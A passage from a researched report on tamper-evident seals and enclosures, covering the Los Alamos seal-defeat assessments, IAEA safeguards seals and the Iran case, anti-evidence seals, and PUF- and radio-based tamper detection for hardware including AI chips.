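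Of the consumers, 75 percent failed to give the right answer when the package had been repaired, and 30 percent failed when it was untouched. If all these wrong answers were a plain "yes" or "no", consumers suspected 30 percent of the untouched packages but only 25 percent of the tampered ones. They could not tell the two apart, and they got most of the untouched packages right only because they tended to trust whatever they saw. Test results therefore have to show missed tampering and false alarms separately.

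In *An Evaluation of Tamper-Resistant Packaging*, Iwaszkiewicz (1991) interviewed consumers individually about five kinds of protection, including shrink bands, blister packs and the safety buttons on jar lids. They judged whether each package had been tampered with, before opening it and again afterwards. They detected tampering better after opening the package, as the Los Alamos grades would suggest, but all five kinds of protection still failed to some degree. The reasons they gave showed that they had often looked at the correct part of the package without seeing the difference, and that some had reached the right verdict for a wrong reason.

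The theses make the Los Alamos packaging result easier to believe. They are weaker evidence about cargo or safeguards seals, because inspectors of those seals can at least compare a serial number with a record and may have had some training.

### Evidence from outside the team

Outsiders cannot repeat most of the team's attacks, because the team did not publish them. Los Alamos National Laboratory said in a news release that the researchers would not single out commercial products or freely share ways to defeat them, but would work with industry and government agencies to improve the seals. This policy is sensible for a security laboratory, but it means readers must take much on trust, such as how closely each "normal inspection" resembled what users really did.

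Johnston and Garcia recommended that assessors publish a summary without sensitive details, so that others can judge how thorough the work was. They wanted reports to include the time needed to practise each attack, the preparation needed away from the site, and any conflict of interest among the assessors. The 2006 summary of results for the 244 seals gives attack times, costs and the time needed to devise an attack, but no times for practice or preparation.

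The team had a stake in the results because it was developing the "anti-evidence" seals, and it presented the results for the 244 seals in a paper about five of its prototypes. There is no sign that this distorted the measurements, and Johnston and colleagues call their own ratings of the new seals "only speculation". Still, a study of the same size by a group with no seal to promote would be better evidence.

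Manufacturers have the opposite interest. Johnston and Garcia complain that vendors often assess their own products and find few vulnerabilities. A manufacturer could fairly reply that the Los Alamos attackers were unusually skilled and that a seal may perform differently in a well-run programme than in a laboratory, but neither point explains why the team needed so little time to think of most attacks.

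Appel's success as an amateur in New Jersey comes closer to an independent replication, and it supports the claim that the attacks do not require a national laboratory. But he tried only a few designs and did not have to get past a trained inspector. He also knew that the Los Alamos team had succeeded, because he had found the study of 94 seals through a web search, as he recounts on the blog Freedom to Tinker.

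Hobbyists also defeat seals. A reader commenting on *Security Seals* (Schneier 2013), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, wrote that his group had consistently won the tamper-evident contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention. Johnston and Warner had joked that defeating seals was too easy to be an interesting hobby, but they also asked what use protocol a hobbyist would test against. That question matters because, without a protocol, a contest can show that amateurs can open and reclose a seal neatly, but not that an inspector at a port or a power plant would miss the tampering.

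It is also uncertain how well the 244 designs represent all seals. Johnston estimated that there were more than 5,000 kinds on the market. The team did not describe its collection as a random sample, and some of the seals came from clients who wanted an assessment. If the team had chosen its 244 at random and defeated every one, a standard calculation would give 95 percent confidence that it could defeat all but about 1.2 percent of the rest. The collection did include seals trusted for serious uses, since more than half were in use for critical applications.

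The data also stop in 2006. Johnston's slides from 2011 still contain the chart for the 244 seals, and his opinion that adhesive labels do not detect tampering effectively "even against amateurs". Manufacturers may have improved their products since then, so the old success rate does not prove that the same team would defeat a seal designed today. But the results give a buyer good reason to ask for an independent attempt to defeat a seal before relying on it.

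## Seals in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, is the main international user of safeguards seals. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and IAEA inspectors check that these states keep their uranium and plutonium in peaceful use.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot stay at every site, so they use seals to keep their measurements valid while they are away. They measure the material in a container and seal it before they leave. If they find the seal untouched when they return, they can assume that the measurement still holds. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". If inspectors lose it, they have to measure the material again. They also seal vault doors, reactor lids, and the IAEA's own cameras and instruments, which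 stay at the site between visits.

The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021. Wagman's article in the agency's magazine, *Small device, big effect*, counts more than 17,000 passive seals for the same year, so the larger figure presumably includes electronic ones. The seals are spread over many places. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

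### From Vienna and back

The IAEA's most widely used seal has been the metal cap seal, a coin-sized copper and brass button that closes a loop of wire. It dates from the 1960s. Weichselbraun's anthropological study of the agency, *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, follows the seal from manufacture to final examination.

A manufacturer in the United States stamps a serial number on each cap. Technicians at the agency's laboratory near Vienna drop molten solder inside and scratch it by hand as it hardens, which leaves a pattern they consider unique. They photograph both halves of the seal and store the pictures in a database.

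At the nuclear facility, an inspector passes the wire around whatever she wants to keep shut and through two holes in the seal. She ties the wire and snaps on the cap, which hides the knot and the scratches. She writes down the seal's serial number and location. The seal may stay there for up to three years.

When an inspector returns, she checks the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire, fits a new seal and takes the old one to Vienna. Technicians there cut it open, look for signs of tampering and compare the scratches with the photograph. The inspector can complete her report only after they have verified the seal.

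Because the technicians open every seal, an intruder would need at least a type 3 defeat to get past them. The procedure also accounts for most of the full cost of a metal seal, which Weichselbraun puts at up to $40, including $3 for materials.

When technicians cannot verify a seal, perhaps because a facility's crew damaged it by accident, the response depends on what the seal protected. If it closed a box of inspection equipment overnight, the inspector may only need to reset the equipment. If it protected a large amount of nuclear material, the inspector reviews the camera footage, questions the operator and arranges an urgent visit to recount the material. One inspector told Weichselbraun that in these cases "everyone's trying to come up with a credible story". The agency can therefore investigate a doubtful seal before accusing a government, which makes false alarms less damaging. But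 a state that had tampered with a seal would also benefit from the search for an innocent explanation.

### Checking the seal on site

With the metal seal, the inspector may be back in Vienna before anyone discovers a problem. The agency's replacement, the field verifiable passive seal, lets her check it at the facility. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, has unique patterns etched into its parts, and needs no battery.

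The inspector attaches the seal, enters its location in a handheld reader and takes three reference photographs, which go to headquarters. On a later visit, she photographs the seal again with the reader and compares the new pictures with the old ones. The reader also records who attached and checked the seal and when, details that inspectors used to write down by hand.

Faster results would give a cheating state less time to prepare an explanation. But an inspection that relies on photographs loses some of the information the Vienna technicians got by cutting seals open. It also depends more on the seal reader, a kind of device that Johnston found inspectors trust too much.

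The IAEA made the first new seals for pilot use in 2022, planned wider use from 2023, and intends to retire the metal seal eventually. Its annual report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers the period to the end of June 2025, describes the new seal as still "gradually" replacing the old one and gives no completion date. Inspectors in 2026 are therefore probably using both.

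The agency has also begun to replace its main electronic seal, and by mid-2025 it had installed the successor at eight facilities in four states. It reports that its electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9 percent of the time. That figure measures how rarely the equipment broke down, not how well it would detect tampering.

### What the assessments show about these seals

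The Los Alamos statistics do not show how well the IAEA's seals work. They pool the 46 safeguards designs with 198 others, so a reader cannot tell whether the 46 took longer to defeat than the collection's median of 43 seconds. Johnston also uses "safeguards" both for a state's protection of its own nuclear material and for international inspections, and the published figures do not separate the two.

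Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) report in *Nuclear safeguards and security* that they had studied at least 20 seals then in use for nuclear purposes somewhere in the world and had defeated all of them quickly with low-tech methods. They found that high-tech electronic seals were often easier to defeat than cheap mechanical ones. However, they do not name the seals or say what kind of inspection each defeat would have survived, which matters a great deal when a laboratory opens every returned seal.

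The agency's own experience is no better evidence. Its technicians told Weichselbraun that the metal seal was robust because nobody had defeated it in more than forty years. She counters with Johnston's remark that, by definition, nobody ever detects a defeated seal. The agency would have the same clean record whether no state had ever tried to defeat the seal or every attempt had succeeded. An inspector's estimate that 99.9 percent of inspections end satisfactorily is weak evidence for the same reason.

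Neither the assessments nor the agency's record therefore settles whether a state could get a particular IAEA seal past the Vienna laboratory.

### When the host state is the adversary

Johnston's main criticism of safeguards is that the agency has adopted equipment designed to catch a different kind of adversary, which is a much easier job (Johnston and Maerli, 2003, *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*).

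A state that protects its own nuclear material is guarding against thieves, terrorists and disloyal employees. These adversaries are usually few, with modest means, and the state has fences, guards and loyal staff to stop them. In treaty monitoring, the suspect is the host state itself. It owns the material and the building, including the walls on which inspectors mount their cameras. Its staff are there when the inspectors are not, and those who help it cheat are obeying their government.

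Johnston and Maerli estimate that a state can draw on a million to a billion times the people and money that a small group can. The range is too wide to be more than an illustration, but a state can clearly hire experts in electronics, espionage and covert entry. It may also have less to fear from being caught, because a thief risks prison or death, while a state may escape even sanctions by stalling or promising to behave better.

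According to Johnston and Maerli, two IAEA seals, including the metal cap seal, were originally American seals for domestic use. Staff at US national laboratories maintained that the seals had been modified before the IAEA adopted them, but Johnston's team examined the modified versions and found the changes very minor.

A seal designed to detect tampering by thieves might also detect tampering by a state, so its origin is not in itself a defect. The argument about the adversary is stronger because it applies to any seal, whatever its origin.

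Johnston and colleagues also warned that inspectors may have to let the host's staff attach or remove seals, because a state may not want foreigners to handle its weapons or nuclear material. Few seals, if any, were then designed to guard against a dishonest installer. Johnston and colleagues recommended better protocols and their own "anti-evidence" seals, which erase a secret on entry. A state might also bribe an inspector, and they complained in 2005 that the agency did little or no background checking on its employees, including inspectors.

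### The agency's precautions

The IAEA combines seals with other checks. It compares a state's accounts with its own measurements, analyses samples, watches sites by camera and satellite, and sends inspectors. At some stores it also uses a laser curtain, which detects entry into an area so that inspectors need not seal every cask. By the end of 2024 it had installed these curtains at five facilities in four states. A state removing a large amount of sealed material might therefore have to defeat both the seal and a camera, and also falsify its accounts.

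Suppose, using invented figures, that a seal and a camera each have an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a diversion. The state would escape both a quarter of the time. That calculation is too optimistic because inspectors use seals to protect the cameras, so the two can fail together. Johnston and Maerli considered protecting cameras in a building that the adversary controls a largely unsolved problem. Remeasuring the material is a better check on a seal, because the result doesn't depend on whether anyone noticed tampering.

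The agency also requires a vulnerability assessment before it puts a seal into use. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010), a paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, warns that a bad result at the end of development can waste years of work or force developers to abandon the product. It recommends that assessors work with the designers from the start, an approach that the General Physics Institute in Moscow had suggested in 1998. This costs more at first and delays deployment, but the designers can correct a weakness while changes are still easy. The method was used to develop an improved adhesive label for the agency, the VOID-3 seal.

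This answers part of Johnston's criticism, since assessors have at least looked for weaknesses in the agency's equipment. The value of a pass depends on how hard they tried to find them, and Johnston put no value on an assessment that finds no weaknesses. He also had a low opinion of adhesive labels. VOID-3 may be an exception, but showing that would require a published account of which attacks the assessors tried and which inspection the tampered seals had to pass.

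In 2020 the agency published about 40 requirements for a new loop seal. The seal needed an identity that inspectors could measure but nobody could reproduce, and a wire that nobody could remove and replace unnoticed. It also had to survive a fall of 1.2 metres, a person's weight, and up to three years at temperatures between −50 and 150 °C. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023) cites a further requirement that the wire stay in place under a constant load of up to 30 kilograms. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States say that commercial loop seals do not meet the agency's requirements.

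Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), writing as IAEA staff in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, say that the agency must balance security against cost and ease of use. They also describe the metal seal as ingrained in safeguards culture, which helps explain why it has lasted so long.

Specialists recommend replacing both individual seals and whole designs from time to time, because an adversary who finds a weakness can exploit it for as long as the design stays in use. The agency generally limits a design to a certain number of years, but it has kept the metal seal for about six decades. If a state had found a way to defeat that seal in the 1980s, the method might still have worked in the 2020s.

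### Sandia's colour-changing seal

Sandia's engineers have tried to build a loop seal that makes tampering obvious. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear plastic disc, 30 millimetres across, filled with fragments of coloured beads. The random arrangement of the fragments identifies the disc. A chemical in the beads turns permanently black when it meets oxygen, so the colours disappear if someone breaks the shell. Pulling out the wire has the same effect, because an internal part collapses and lets in air.

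The discs worked well as a demonstration. They survived drops of three metres and forces of 350 pounds, and those the engineers deliberately pierced usually turned black within an hour or two. But the engineers had to leave out 5 of the 83 discs made for the tests, about 6 percent, because they gave false alarms before being used to seal anything. One changed colour after leaving the oxygen-free chamber, and the other four did so when the engineers inserted the wire.

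Ageing was a more serious problem. Within three or four months at room temperature, discs with openings for the wire darkened enough for an inspector to suspect tampering. Heat, ultraviolet light and strong radiation made them darken faster. White and colleagues built another 85 discs in 17 variations to find the cause, and traced it to the soft plugs that the wire passes through. Only discs without plugs kept their colour, but they cannot hold a wire.

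A seal that stays in the field for up to three years must not change colour by itself after four months, because the agency's inspectors would soon learn to disregard the colour change that is supposed to alert them. The tests also covered only durability and simple breaches, not attempts by a skilled team to defeat the seal.

Smartt's *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* describes a second version of the Puck seal, developed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An added chip lets inspectors identify the seal from a distance and monitors whether its wire is intact. The engineers designed this version for dry stores of spent reactor fuel, where inspectors have many casks to check and are exposed to radiation as they work.

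### Iran removes the seals

Iran has removed IAEA seals openly, and its case shows what a seal can do when a state does not try to hide the break. In November 2004, Iran agreed with France, Germany and the United Kingdom to suspend its work on converting and enriching uranium while they negotiated. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Iran voluntarily accepted seals on the idle equipment.

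The talks went badly, and on 1 August 2005 Iran notified the IAEA that it would resume conversion at its plant in Isfahan. By 10 August it had removed the remaining seals there. The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, held an emergency meeting and urged Iran to stop. In September the board found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement. Iran broke more seals in January 2006 at its enrichment plant in Natanz, and on 4 February the board referred the case to the UN Security Council.

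Iran had announced the restart, so the seals were not needed to reveal it. They were valuable because Iran could not restart secretly unless it was confident of defeating them or hiding the work in some other way. They also gave other governments a definite event to respond to. At a news conference, the American envoy held up one of the agency's seals as he praised the board's resolution.

Weichselbraun's account shows that the response depended on more than the seals. Iran had already removed seals from centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in mid-2004. That removal drew no comparable outcry, even though the agency reported that it could not monitor the centrifuges effectively without the seals. When Iran removed seals in August 2005, the agency could still monitor the plant. An Iranian diplomat who took part in the talks told Weichselbraun that the difference was the 2004 agreement,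 which the second removal appeared to break. The finding of noncompliance also rested on conduct that the agency had described two years earlier.

An open break therefore gives clear evidence of what a state has done, but other governments must decide what it means and whether to act. The Iranian case does not show how well the seals would have worked against a secret attempt to defeat them.

### When inspectors cannot return

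Inspectors can also lose their knowledge of sealed material without anyone touching the seals. In June 2022 Iran removed the monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under a 2015 nuclear deal, and the agency reported that it lost continuity of knowledge as a result (IAEA, 2025). A larger loss followed in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. A few days before the attacks, the agency had verified more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent (weapons-grade uranium is roughly 90 percent enriched).

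A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gave an estimate of 440.9 kilograms for Iran's stock of this uranium on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. The agency could provide no information on the current amount, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Its inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the start of June 2026, but they had no access to Iran's other declared facilities during the reporting period, even those that the June 2025 attacks had not damaged.

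The agency believes that much of the uranium enriched to 60 percent is in tunnels at Isfahan. In a 2026 interview reported in The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear chief*, its director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had been unable to confirm that either the material or the agency's seals were still there. He called his account a "best estimate".

The agency has had to rely on satellite images, which cannot show whether a seal inside a tunnel is intact. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance and asked to check the material. In March Grossi told reporters that observers had seen no movement suggesting that anyone had removed the material (Al-Monitor, 2026).

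Inspectors have to reach a seal to check it, so even an undefeatable seal would not have solved this problem. When inspectors return, the seals may be harder to interpret. A bomb or a falling roof could have broken them, so damage would not prove that Iran had opened a container. If the seals looked intact, Iran would still have had many more months to tamper with them than the agency had planned. In either case the inspectors would have good reason to measure the uranium again.

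In November 2026, Iran was still refusing inspectors access to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting that month. The IAEA was also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan where its inspectors had never had the chance to attach a seal. According to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026), Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and the agency planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

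## Enclosures that erase a secret when opened

To defeat an ordinary seal, an intruder has to hide the evidence of his entry. Roger Johnston and his colleagues tried to design seals that leave no evidence for him to hide. Such a seal stores a secret number when the user closes the container and erases it if it detects entry. The inspector later checks that the number is still there. Even if the intruder recloses the container perfectly, he cannot restore the number because he does not know it.

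Johnston called these "anti-evidence" seals because they store evidence that nobody has broken in yet. Makers of secure computer hardware use the same principle in enclosures that erase a chip's keys when opened. In both cases, the hard part is detecting every intrusion without also erasing the secret on a hot day or when a battery runs low.

### Four prototype seals

Johnston and Warner (2006), in *Anti-Evidence Seals*, describe four prototypes with parts costing between $5 and $20 per seal.

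The cheapest seal has five lights and five buttons. When the user starts it, it picks two random numbers, a combination and a secret, and flashes both so that she can write them down. She then puts the seal inside the container, where its light sensor detects when the container is opened. At the end of the journey, the inspector opens the container and has one minute to enter the combination. If it is correct, the seal flashes the secret, which the inspector compares with the record.

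An intruder has the same minute to enter the combination. If he enters nothing, the seal erases both numbers. If he enters a wrong combination, the seal erases them at once and flashes a false number that he cannot tell from the real one. There are 25 possible numbers, so he has a 4 percent chance of guessing the combination. He has the same chance of guessing the secret number, which he could then program into a counterfeit seal.

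Another prototype, the Time Trap, needs no combination. Every minute it computes a two-letter code from the time and a secret key, but doesn't display the code. When anyone opens the container, the seal erases the key within microseconds and permanently displays the time of opening and the code for that minute. Suppose a thief opens a truck at 2:10 and the inspector opens it at 9:30. The inspector expects to see 9:30 and the matching code. The thief has seen the code for 2:10, but without the key he can't work out the one for 9:30. His chance of guessing it is 1 in 169.

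A third prototype responds to the correct password with one of 135 spoken slogans from a fictitious trucking company, and the inspector ticks the slogan on a list. Johnston and Warner chose speech because automated readers tend to distract inspectors from the shipment itself. The slogan should also discourage gundecking, since an inspector who hasn't gone to the truck won't know which one to tick.

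The percentages describe only the thief's chance of guessing correctly, which is easy to reduce. Using four letters instead of two would lower it to 1 in 28,561. It is harder to make sure that the seal detects the thief at all. If he gets in without setting off a sensor, the secret survives and the inspector will conclude that nobody entered.

Johnston and Warner's own list of problems includes "sneaking past the sensors", battery life, the choice and number of sensors, the control and erasure of keys and passwords, and open questions about reliability and false alarms. An extra sensor may catch an intruder the others miss, but it uses power and adds another way for a bump or cold weather to erase the secret. The first problem on the list is that nobody is interested in better seals, and these seals also require more work than most users now do.

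### Sending "all OK" instead of an alarm

Johnston and Warner apply the same idea to live monitoring of moving cargo. A thief can defeat an ordinary alarm by blocking its message. Their alternative, "Town Crier" monitoring, sends a short "all OK" code from time to time, and only the owner knows which code is correct at any moment. If a code is missing or wrong, the owner suspects a break-in, so a thief who blocks the signal is easier to notice.

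The codes can be very short. Johnston and Warner suggest anything from a byte per second to a single bit per minute. At one bit per minute, a thief who sends random bits has an even chance of being right each minute, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right for ten minutes in a row.

Silence can also have an innocent cause, such as a long tunnel, so the owner has to decide how many missing codes to tolerate before sending someone to look. Tolerating more prevents false alarms but gives a thief more time. If nobody can respond quickly, Johnston and Warner see no need for live monitoring.

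### Meshes that erase keys

Earlier, some mechanical cipher machines erased their key settings when someone opened the case, as the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson recounts in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. A modern successor is the hardware security module, a computer in a protected enclosure that stores cryptographic keys and uses them for its owner. Banks use these modules to protect customers' PINs.

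Unlike a seal, such a module has to contain its own examination equipment and run it continuously, as Götte and Scheuermann (2022) point out in *Can't Touch This*. It therefore needs constant power, and they include in their definition that a module destroys its contents when the power fails.

In early modules, the key memory drew its power through switches on the lid, so opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys. Bank staff therefore had to reload the keys whenever maintenance crews changed the batteries. Anderson considers maintenance engineers the hardest opponents to stop, because a dishonest one could switch off the sensors during one service call and take the keys on a later one. By the turn of the century, makers of better products had moved the batteries and other serviceable parts outside the protected core.

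High-end modules now have a flexible sheet of fine conducting lines wrapped around the core. A circuit inside monitors the lines' electrical properties. Anyone who cuts or drills through the sheet is likely to break a line or connect two of them, which changes the measured resistance. The circuit then erases the keys, ideally before the intruder can reach the memory.

The IBM 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s, had four overlapping zigzag patterns in its sheet. IBM embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material to make the lines hard for an attacker to find. Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the module between 2000 and 2005, but he writes that they "never figured out how to attack the hardware." They did find flaws in the commands that its banking software accepted. These flaws let a programmer with access to the host computer obtain PINs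 or keys without opening the enclosure, so the mesh offered no protection.

Erasure can also fail. Some memory chips keep their contents for a while after losing power, and for longer when they are cold, so the better modules have temperature sensors and treat severe cold as an intrusion. This causes expensive false alarms. An aircraft hold can get as cold as −40 °C, and Anderson's group has bought modules on eBay that were dead on arrival. Military equipment is even harder to design because it must tolerate temperatures from −55 to +155 °C.

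### What certification shows

Most buyers can't test such an enclosure themselves, so they rely on certificates. FIPS 140-3, the current US government standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. From level 3 upward, a module must detect physical attacks and erase its keys in response, as Staat, Tobisch and colleagues explain in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021). Level 4 requires an enclosure that completely surrounds the module and is very likely to detect penetration from any direction. The module must also protect its keys when temperature or voltage leaves the normal range.

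Levels 3 and 4, the top two, can look very different in practice. Staat and colleagues mention a level 3 module with a hard metal case, a removable cover and a tamper switch. Their level 4 example, IBM's 4767, is enclosed in a mesh and has voltage and temperature sensors. Anderson calls the gap between the levels huge and writes that experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack.

His assessment concerns earlier versions of the standard. The 4758 was the first commercial product to reach level 4, under the 1994 version. IBM designed it to withstand "funded organizations", which can assemble teams of specialists with the most advanced tools. Anderson considers this category a little dated, because clever outsiders can now rent the same equipment.

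A level 4 certificate is good evidence about the enclosure of one module. It does not cover the server around the module, or all the applications that may later run on it. Anderson's group succeeded by exploiting an application.

Certified devices can also have physical weaknesses. In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Anderson published a study of two certified payment terminals, the devices in which shoppers insert a card and type a PIN. They got past the tamper protection of both and could extract card details and PINs. The individual protections mostly worked as intended, but the designers had combined them badly. The researchers also faulted the certification process.

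Two terminal models are too few to show how often certification fails, and they did not have to meet FIPS level 4. But the result is a reason to ask what the evaluators attacked, because an evaluator who checks that each sensor works may still miss a way around all of them.

### An enclosure without a battery

A battery-backed mesh has to keep working from the day the module leaves the factory, even if the owner switches it on only occasionally. The battery limits the module's life, because when it runs flat the module loses its key, just as it would after an intrusion. A newer kind of enclosure avoids this by not storing the key while the power is off. The device computes the key from the enclosure's physical properties each time it starts.

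Some enclosures that erase a secret when opened use a physical unclonable function (PUF), a measurement of random manufacturing variation that serves as a fingerprint. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends exploring PUFs for AI hardware because they could remove the need for batteries.

A German research group presented one such enclosure, an envelope called B-TREPID, in 2018. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes it and a later version that covers only the top or bottom of a circuit board. The envelope is a foil about 0.3 mm thick, with two layers of 16 copper electrodes. Where electrodes from the two layers cross, they can hold a small electric charge. This capacitance varies slightly between crossings because no two electrodes are exactly alike. A circuit measures the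 difference in capacitance between pairs of crossings, which gives 128 values.

The manufacturer enrols each envelope once. The circuit measures the 128 values and rounds each to one of, say, eight levels, which gives 128 symbols. A random number generator picks a secret, and an encoder turns it into a codeword, a string of 128 symbols with enough redundancy to correct errors. The device stores the difference between the codeword and the measured symbols, known as helper data, but not the secret or the measurements.

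Suppose one measured symbol is 5 and the matching codeword symbol is 3. The levels run from 0 to 7, then wrap around to 0. The helper value is 6, because 5 + 6 = 11, and 11 − 8 = 3. At the next start, the circuit measures the foil again. If it gets 5, adding 6 gives 3. If warmth has shifted the measurement to 6, the result is 4, which is the wrong symbol.

Error correction removes the wrong symbols, if there are not too many, and recovers the secret. The device uses this secret as a key to decrypt its other keys. If decryption works, the device starts normally; otherwise, it raises an alarm and erases its sensitive data.

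A drill hole destroys electrodes and changes many of the values, so the device can no longer compute the key. An intruder who tears off the envelope while the power is off finds only encrypted data and has destroyed the means of decrypting it. Petrie and Aarne point out that this stops anyone from using an AI chip after tampering only if the encrypted data includes something the chip needs to operate.

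The fingerprint gives less protection while the device is running because the key is already in memory, so the device also has to watch the foil for sudden changes. One measuring circuit took 50 milliseconds to read a whole enclosure, but Petrie and Aarne warn that generating a key might take seconds in total. They suggest adding sensors that respond within milliseconds.

B-TREPID's designers wanted it to detect holes about 0.3 mm wide. A hole of that size destroys two electrodes and removes about 80 of the foil's estimated 560 bits of randomness. Garb and colleagues leave smaller holes to other defences, such as a thicker casing.

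### Weather and drilling

Heat also changes the capacitances. Garb and colleagues studied measurements of the later version between −20 and 60 °C. Most values differed from those at 20 °C by no more than 700 of the circuit's measuring units, though the largest difference was 1,500. Drilling had a stronger but uneven effect, increasing the overall spread of the values by 787 units, compared with 207 for heat.

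Suppose, for example, that the error-correcting code can correct any 10 wrong symbols out of 128. If the weather makes 6 symbols wrong, the device still recovers its key. An intrusion that makes 20 wrong destroys the key. But if a more careful intrusion makes only 8 wrong, the code corrects those too, and the device starts normally despite the hole in its enclosure.

If the neat intrusion and the weather affected different symbols on the same day, the device would have 14 errors and lose its key. An intruder could wait for milder weather. The designer could choose a code that corrects only 7 errors, which would correct the errors that weather usually causes and still detect the neat intrusion. But on a day hot enough to make 8 symbols wrong, the device would lose its key without any intrusion. No limit on the number of errors can distinguish weather from intrusion if both can cause the same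 number.

Heat tends to cause small errors in many values, while a hole causes large errors in some of them. Researchers had therefore proposed codes that correct only small errors.

The key may not be safe even after the intrusion that causes 20 errors. The device has no record of which symbols are wrong, but the intruder may know which ones he damaged. A code that can correct any 10 errors in unknown places can also fill in 20 gaps in known places. If the intruder could accurately read the other 108 symbols and the helper data, he could recover the key even though the device could not. The designer therefore has to work out how much an intruder could learn from the undamaged part of the foil.

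### A code that favours the owner

Garb and colleagues borrowed a solution from communications theory. In 1975, Aaron Wyner analysed the case where a message reaches both its intended receiver and a wiretapper, who gets a noisier copy. He showed that a suitable code can let the receiver read the message reliably while giving the wiretapper almost no information about it. In the enclosure, the receiver is the same device at a later date, which has to deal with errors from noise and heat. The wiretapper is the intruder, who has to deal with the damage from his drill on top of those errors.

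The code has 128 positions. Garb and colleagues used simulation to estimate how reliably the device and the intruder could each read every position. They put fixed values in the positions that neither could read well, and random filler in those that both could read. The remaining positions, which the device can read and the intruder mostly cannot, protect the secret.

Their best design could recover a 306-bit secret, and an intruder would still have to guess the equivalent of 100 unknown bits, or 2^100 possibilities. In simulation at 20 °C, the device failed to recover its secret one to four times per million attempts, depending on the decoder, and each failure would be a false alarm. The design allows for temperatures from 5 to 35 °C, a narrow range for an enclosure that might surround hot AI accelerators.

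Three years later, Maringer and Hiller's *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) showed that the design could not deliver the 100 bits. A hole of the assumed size destroys 23 of the 128 values, about 18 percent. With eight levels, each value contains three bits, so the intruder is missing only 69 bits and would have to try at most 2^69 possibilities, about two billion times fewer than 2^100.

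Maringer and Hiller also calculated that a foil needs at least 389 values to provide 100 bits of security, with one failed start in a million and no leak through the helper data. For 128 bits, a common target in cryptography, a foil with eight levels needs at least 459 values. They proved that about 1,400 values are enough with four levels, roughly eleven times as many as B-TREPID has. They think manufacturers could fit in enough values by making the electrodes smaller.

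In the same calculation, reducing failed starts from one in a million to one in a billion hardly changes the figure of 1,400. But if an intruder can get in by destroying 10 percent of the values instead of 18 percent, the number known to be enough rises to 2,664. Detecting smaller holes therefore adds far more values than preventing false alarms from random noise. The calculation covers measurement noise but not heat, so an enclosure for a wide range of temperatures may need more values still.

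### Radio waves inside the case

Wrapping a delicate foil around a whole server is difficult, so Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside the server's metal case. One antenna sends a signal, which bounces off the boards, cables and walls before it reaches the other. Opening the lid or inserting an object changes the reflections. The device compares each measurement with a reference taken when the case was known to be intact, and erases its secrets if the difference exceeds a threshold.

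After a repair, the owner can close the case and record a new reference, which is impossible with a mesh that has to be broken to get in. But this enclosure again needs constant power, and the device must treat a power failure as a break-in.

A robot lowered metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm deep. The team then tested a working server for ten days, using needles 1 mm thick inserted to 40 mm. The server's processors alternated between idling and full load, which changed their temperature by more than 20 °C. With the threshold set just high enough to avoid false alarms, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108.

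The ten days without a false alarm are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers chose the threshold to fit the undisturbed measurements. Another ten days might have produced some false alarms. The researchers tested only metal needles, and only in the region that the antennas covered well. They did not test the vibration, shocks, and larger changes in temperature and humidity that a server would go through on its way from a factory.

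Even an ordinary cooling fan can cause problems. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) repeated the needle test on a desktop computer at 250 positions, with a 0.3 mm thick needle inserted 20 mm deep. They used a much narrower band of frequencies than the first team, which makes it easier to comply with radio regulations but harder to detect the needle.

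They also installed a reflecting surface, a circuit board whose 64 elements can each reflect radio waves in two ways. They adjusted the elements while the fan was running, looking for a setting in which the fan hardly affected the signal.

| Setting of the surface | Fan | Threshold chosen with | False alarms | Missed insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | off | fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | on | fan off | 83% | 7% |
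| Random | on | fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Adjusted | on | fan off | 2% | 20% |
| Adjusted | on | fan on | 0% | 23% |

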